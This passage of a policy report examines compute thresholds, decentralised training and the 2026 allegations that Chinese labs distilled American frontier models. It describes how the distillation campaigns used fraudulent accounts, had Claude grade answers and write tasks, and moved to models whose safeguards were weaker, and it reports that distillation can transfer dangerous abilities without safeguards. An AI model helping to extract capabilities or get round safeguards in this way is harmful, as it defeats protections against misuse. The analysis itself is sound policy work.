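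Decentralised training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for those of the leading companies. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small firms can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the EU threshold but well short of today's largest runs. A network as large as Bitcoin's, with equipment worth about $30 billion, could perform far more.

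More contributors also make training less efficient. With the method behind INTELLECT-1, going from one group of computers to eight wastes about a third of the computation. By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single site.

A large company could spread training across several of its own data centres much more easily. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Governments could still find the sites, because each would draw at least 300 megawatts.

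Companies still prefer large campuses where they can get the electricity. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in one cluster. Cursor's earlier rollouts came from two continents. It has since begun training a much larger model at Colossus 2, a site with computing power equal to a million H100s, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The largest training efforts are likely to stay visible for some years, but runs just above the EU threshold may not.

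### Whose computation is it?

The computing power used to train a model is harder to measure when another model produces its training data. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, each with a large amount of reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. A regulator could count the computing power used to train the specialists as part of the final model's total, or attribute it to separate models that DeepSeek did not release.

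Suppose a developer trains four models in turn, each from scratch. Training each one takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and each then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training data for the next. The table gives each model's total under three accounting rules, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The EU threshold is 10 in these units.

| Model | Its own training only | Adding generation of its training data | Adding all earlier models too |
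|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 22 |

The European Commission's guidelines broadly follow the middle rule, so none of the four models would cross the threshold, and neither would later models in the series. If the developer counted every earlier model, the third would cross it. But that rule would cover even a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a very large one, and it would count the same computation again for each model trained on those answers. A regulator could divide the teacher's computation among its students according to how much data each received, but this would require detailed records and could understate the teacher's contribution when a student learns a lot from a small amount of data.

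Several companies may also each do part of the computation behind one model. Moonshot AI trained the base model for Composer 2 and published its weights. Cursor trained the model further, and a third company, Fireworks AI, ran the chips that generated the rollouts. None of the three has a complete record of the computation.

### Serving customers or training successors

Ord describes two possible uses for the growing computation devoted to running models. If developers use it to answer customers, outsiders learn a good deal, because anyone willing to pay can try the best models. A new ability would also spread slowly at first. If each answer took 100 times as much computation, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord suggests that policymakers might then see a human-level system demonstrated before it was cheap enough to transform the economy.

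Developers could spend computing power on training successors. They would train a new model to quickly produce the answers that an earlier model reached through long reasoning, then have the new model reason at length, and repeat the cycle. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, over about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

Language models might stop improving after a few rounds of training on their own output, and when Ord wrote in October 2025 he had not seen a company make the cycle work. Two months later, DeepSeek reported results for one part of the cycle. Models trained on data from specialist models did almost as well as the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

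Outsiders would know less in this case because the strongest models might have no customers. Governments couldn't tell whether progress was speeding up, and the public wouldn't experience the new abilities until a company released them all at once.

### Counting chips and regulating companies

Defenders of compute governance reply that governments can still count the world's chips. Epoch AI put the total at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and no single data centre held as much as 2% of them. Epoch AI also tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and publishes estimates of chip sales.

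The world total of computing power is too coarse to reveal a particular training run. At 30% of peak speed, about 39,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A 1% error in the total would be 157,000 chips, enough for four such runs. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power is also outside the leading developers.

Regulators therefore need to know who controls the chips. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of training a leading model, even if the training is split across many sites (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). A government can question a dozen companies much more easily than it can monitor every data centre.

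Thresholds could also apply to companies instead of models, which Ord suggests may be needed if developers keep their best models private. For example, a law could cover any company that uses more than a set amount of computing power for AI research and training in a year. In the four-model example, the regulator would add up the company's use without deciding which model each FLOP counted toward. It could check the total against chip purchases and rental bills. The duties would begin whether or not the company released anything.

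Cases where no single company does all the work are harder. A company threshold might miss Cursor if Moonshot's and Fireworks AI's computing didn't count towards its total. Open networks are harder still, because in Pluralis-8B's design no participant holds the complete model. Caputo warns that more companies may reach the frontier once pretraining matters less, so a list of known developers could quickly go out of date. Combining company thresholds for large developers with model thresholds or tests for everyone else would help.

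### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI or another leading developer could test Ord's estimate by publishing scores on several tests at several levels of reinforcement learning, with answer length held constant. If ten times more reinforcement learning keeps raising scores only as much as three times more computation per answer does, Ord is right. If it raises them as much as ten times more computation per answer, reinforcement learning scales about as well as longer answers do. Pretraining would have to stay the same, which rules out most comparisons between commercial models.

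To judge whether computing power is still visible, governments should track the size of the largest decentralised training run. If the growth that Epoch AI measured had continued, such a run would pass 10^25 FLOP around the end of 2026. Pluralis-8B used about a four-hundredth of that. Governments should also ask leading developers how much of their rollout generation happens outside their main campuses. A large and rising share would mean that monitoring the biggest sites was no longer enough.

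Companies would also need to report how they divide their computing power among serving customers, doing research and generating training data, and how far their best internal model is ahead of their best public one. If most of the added computing power goes to serving customers and the gap stays at a few weeks, outsiders can follow progress by using the products. If internal use grows faster and the gap widens, outsiders will need access to the companies' records.

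## Can the outputs of leading models be kept from rivals?

A company that uses its best model only internally keeps the model's answers to itself, but once it sells access, customers can save the answers and train another model on them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems while learning to reason. A developer that starts with R1's correct solutions can skip most of those attempts.

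How well leading companies can keep their models' outputs from rivals affects the value of almost every other lever, because rules on the leader's chips, tests and releases delay rivals only until they have copied its model. If the outputs can be protected, they become a new proprietary dataset and a barrier to entry, much like the private archives of the pretraining era.

### How distillation works

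Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at fixing software bugs.

1. The developer collects prompts, such as 100,000 repositories with failing tests.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts each task, and the developer saves its answers along with any reasoning it shows.
3. The developer runs the tests and throws away the attempts that failed.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the remaining transcripts more probable.

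The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score at the end of a long rollout. The student can also learn from problems it would never have solved alone.

In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues described in 2015, the student also sees the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. Training then reduces

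loss = −Σ q ln p

where q is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and p is the student's. AlphaGo Zero used the same term to imitate its own search. If the teacher gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns all three numbers at once. Companies that sell access usually return little more than the text, so a rival sees one token at a time and needs many samples to learn the same thing.

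Developers can get more than answers from a rival's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic later accused the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) of having Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, and Alibaba of using it to help develop environments. Specialist vendors sell such tasks and environments for hundreds or thousands of dollars apiece, so a rival's model can also replace part of that market.

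### What a student can and can't pick up

DeepSeek published one of the few direct comparisons in 2025. It took an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on R1's outputs. The first solved 47.0% of problems on the 2024 AIME maths competition and the second 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. Distillation therefore closed most of the gap that reinforcement learning had left:

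share of gap closed = (72.6 − 47.0) ÷ (79.8 − 47.0) = 78%

It can also take very little data. In another 2025 experiment, called s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the model went from solving 8 of 30 AIME problems to solving 15.

Both students started from base models that had already been trained on trillions of tokens, and both experiments tested mathematics, where learning a good method can improve results a lot. Facts are harder to transfer. When Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, people at first rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style, and they improved little on tests of knowledge that the training examples didn't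 cover.

A student also doesn't reliably inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation helped a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even though the transcripts contained little about either subject. If that is right, a company can't keep rivals from copying those abilities just by having its model refuse dangerous questions. But Anthropic gives no measurements and has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

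### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used another 25,000 such accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The September report gave higher numbers and also named Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

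| Company | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not named | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not named | No total |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not named | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not named | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
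| SenseTime | Not named | Not named | No total |

The figures are minimums. Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding up the columns would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

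In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

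SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges. That total combines Anthropic's February and June figures, so it isn't separate evidence. SCSP itself describes the figures as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified.

### Why the number of exchanges doesn't settle much

Anthropic and the agencies give good reason to think the campaigns happened, but much less evidence about how far the campaigns improved anyone's models. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the effort that distillation is central, but a company might make millions of cheap queries even for a small gain.

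The totals also seem to mix several uses. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it already had. But the s1 experiment needed only 1,000 examples, so a small total doesn't prove a campaign was harmless.

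Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several others on the list existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

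Trends in ability don't clearly support the agencies' conclusion either. Approximate scores from Epoch AI's index of general capability, reproduced by SCSP, put China's best model about 26 points behind America's in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November. The agencies say distillation began in late 2024, but most of the catching up happened before then or within a few months, and the gap widened during 2025 while the alleged distillation continued. The agencies may have missed earlier campaigns, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. SCSP points out that benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of copying from those of Chinese companies' own engineering.

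Anthropic argues that distillation campaigns make chip export controls look less effective than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for ones the rival developed itself. It adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, which is true of training the student. But the teacher's outputs come from chips that the American company runs, so a rival short of chips gets some of its computation done by the company it is trying to catch. In the earlier worked example, this saved between a quarter and more than three-quarters of the computation, depending on how many samples the developer rejected.

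### The replies

Alibaba hadn't responded to questions from China's state-run Global Times about the June accusation. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian also said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic accepts this but objects to the fake accounts and the scale, which Tian's point doesn't address. DeepSeek denies that it deliberately put OpenAI's answers into V3's pretraining data.

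In September, China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

Others dispute the word "theft". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A company can still forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, but breaking that rule is a breach of contract. Using stolen payment details or false identities is fraud regardless of how the outputs are used.

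### Kimi K3: copied or built?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. In the company's benchmarks, it generally scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Within days, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Neither official published the evidence, and the September advisory repeats the claim about Fable 5 without adding any.

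A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained a leading model in a record 15 days. The blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, counts 37 days between the two releases. Either interval is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, but distillation can come at the end of training. Suppose Moonshot had 23 million exchanges, the number Anthropic reports for May to July, and each contained 5,000 tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so training on all of them once would take

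6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 1.15 × 10^11 = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP

760 H100s could do this in about two days at the chip speed assumed earlier, or in nine days at a quarter of that speed. Collecting data can be quick too, since Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Xian's reply rules out that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 to finish it.

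Anthropic's own account supports the accusation less than one might expect. Its description of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable. The overview of the same report allows for a single distillation case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the only one described is Zhipu's unsuccessful attempt. The government may have evidence that Anthropic didn't see, for instance from a company that hosts Claude. Until such evidence is published, the case that Moonshot distilled Claude is much stronger than the case that K3 depends on Fable.

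There is also good evidence that Moonshot did much of the work itself. A year before Fable 5 came out, its report on the previous model, *Kimi K2* (2025), described generating agent tasks on a large scale and training in real and simulated environments. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2, and design changes that made training about 2.5 times as efficient. Those improvements alone should have produced a much better model. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on many tests, which a model trained only to imitate Opus models would be unlikely to do.

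The AI Daily Brief reports that some users saw K3 briefly call itself Claude when asked about the weather in New York. This is weak evidence of copying, because K3 could have picked up the name from the many Claude answers on the web. And if Moonshot really was passing some customers' requests to Claude, the answer may have come from Claude itself.

Mowshowitz concludes in *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that distillation, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's capabilities but explains nowhere near all of them. He notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If distillation from Fable had been decisive, K3 should have scored above that trend, unless earlier Chinese models had benefited from distillation just as much.

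K3 is weakest at hacking. In the British and American institutes' simulated attack, it trailed the best US models by more than expected from its general scores. Hacking is also where Fable's safeguards withhold the most, which may have limited what K3 could learn from Fable's outputs. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

Copying and investment partly overlap. A company that has Claude write tasks and grade answers is building its own training environments with a rival's help, and an outsider examining the finished model couldn't easily tell how much each company contributed.

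### Making outputs harder to use

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This slows distillation and gives Anthropic grounds to close accounts, but all the volumes in the table were obtained despite the restriction. Anthropic has since added software that looks for distillation in customers' requests, and it requires proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use in unsupported countries. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which gives a student model less to imitate.

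Anthropic reports one case in which such measures worked. Zhipu's staff tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable but gave up after finding that its safeguards degraded the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A company that protects its outputs well may therefore mostly drive distillers to its competitors, which is a good argument for the shared warnings the three agencies recommend.

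The agencies also want companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the outputs are less useful as training data. This is riskier, because detectors make mistakes and an innocent customer wouldn't know that the answers were worse. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest would flag 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 49,875 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the accounts receiving degraded answers would be honest.

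Safety researchers would be among the people most likely to be harmed by measures against distillation. They also send thousands of similar prompts and ask models to explain their reasoning, so their requests can look like distillation. If a company altered its answers to an evaluator it hadn't recognised, the published results would not reflect the model other people use. Hiding a model's reasoning also removes evidence that outsiders could use to study whether it is honest. Companies could reduce the harm by registering evaluators and guaranteeing them unaltered outputs.

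The surest protection is to sell no access to the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the public can use. But withholding a model also keeps it from ordinary customers and independent testers, and gives up most of the income.

Even perfect screening wouldn't prevent copying. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn the answers it receives into training data. Screening and contracts can limit how much a rival collects and how quickly, but they can't recall text a customer has already saved.

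### The bill in Congress and possible sanctions

Existing American law is poorly suited to dealing with distillation. Huxiu explains that prosecutors have trouble using the computer fraud law against people abroad, and that a company suing over trade secrets would have to prove a link between particular outputs and a competitor's abilities. The public evidence does not establish such a link.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would avoid the problem by using export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that extract models' abilities, and by publishing a list of offenders. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection, according to SUN Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese report on doubts about the bill. Huxiu wrote in July that the full House had passed it. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the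 federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

Critics cited by SUN Media object that the bill relies on breaches of a company's terms of service. Those terms differ between companies and can change at any time, so a private firm could in effect decide what triggers federal sanctions. The critics also worry that the list could be based on companies' accusations, and they want the bill to explicitly protect open-source work and safety research. They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require a public summary of the evidence against each company. Both changes seem worth making, since the advisory shows how loosely even the government can describe a case.

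A separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance would take longer to have an effect, but it would do less harm if the government had overestimated the problem.

The administration could also act without Congress. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and Hansen wants the Commerce Department to put the companies on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling them controlled goods or technology. Fedasiuk agrees that the government already has the powers it needs, but would use them only against industrial-scale fraud. He expects stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

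Two of the accused companies were already on the Entity List when the alleged campaigns took place. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. A listing can cut a company off from chips and suppliers, which may deter others, but it doesn't stop anyone from opening an account under a false name.

### Who else would pay

Developers everywhere use distillation to make cheap models. Xiaomi, for example, distilled a small model from its own larger one and released it, with environments for further training, as a common starting point for other researchers (*MiMo-V2.6* (2026)). Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of earlier using Claude to improve its training data. Anthropic hasn't said that any of that data went into MiMo-V2.6, but researchers who download such a model can't check, so a broad law on distillation could leave them unsure whether they may build on it.

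Fedasiuk warns that making every model impossible to distil would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. Those companies could still train on the outputs of their own best models, including unreleased ones, while a new American firm might have to buy every task and generate every rollout itself. The leading companies also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, which weakens their claim to control what others learn from those models.

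Governments could target fraud without creating this advantage. They could punish the use of false identities and stolen payment details while still letting companies license their outputs for training. Competition authorities could check that leading developers don't refuse licences just to keep out smaller rivals. For models with dangerous abilities, a government might reasonably forbid such licences until the developer of the student model has shown that it has its own safeguards.

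### What would settle the matter

DeepSeek's comparison shows how to measure the effect of distillation, but it used a small student model and the company's own model as the teacher. Anthropic or a government institute could repeat it on a larger scale. They would train copies of one base model in the same environments with the same total computation, adding 0, 10,000, 1 million or 20 million transcripts from a stronger model. At each level, they would measure how much of the gap with the stronger model had closed in mathematics, long software tasks, factual knowledge and hacking. Detecting and blocking large campaigns would achieve little if most of the gain came from the first 10,000 transcripts, but much more if the gain kept growing into the millions.

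Researchers could test how much distillation helps Chinese developers by measuring how long they take to match the abilities of Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, and comparing this with the time they took to match earlier models that anyone could query. A much longer delay would suggest that distillation accounted for much of their earlier progress. However, Fable belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview and is sold publicly, so developers could distill from it instead. The chip rules also tightened in November, which could slow the same companies regardless of which models they can query.

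Comparing abilities within one model would avoid some of these problems. Fable's safeguards block help with hacking but not with ordinary programming, while a shortage of chips should slow progress in both. If Chinese models keep pace in programming but fall further behind in hacking, restrictions on outputs are probably having an effect. Researchers would also need to know how much each company had invested in hacking environments, which they could learn only from the companies' own training records.
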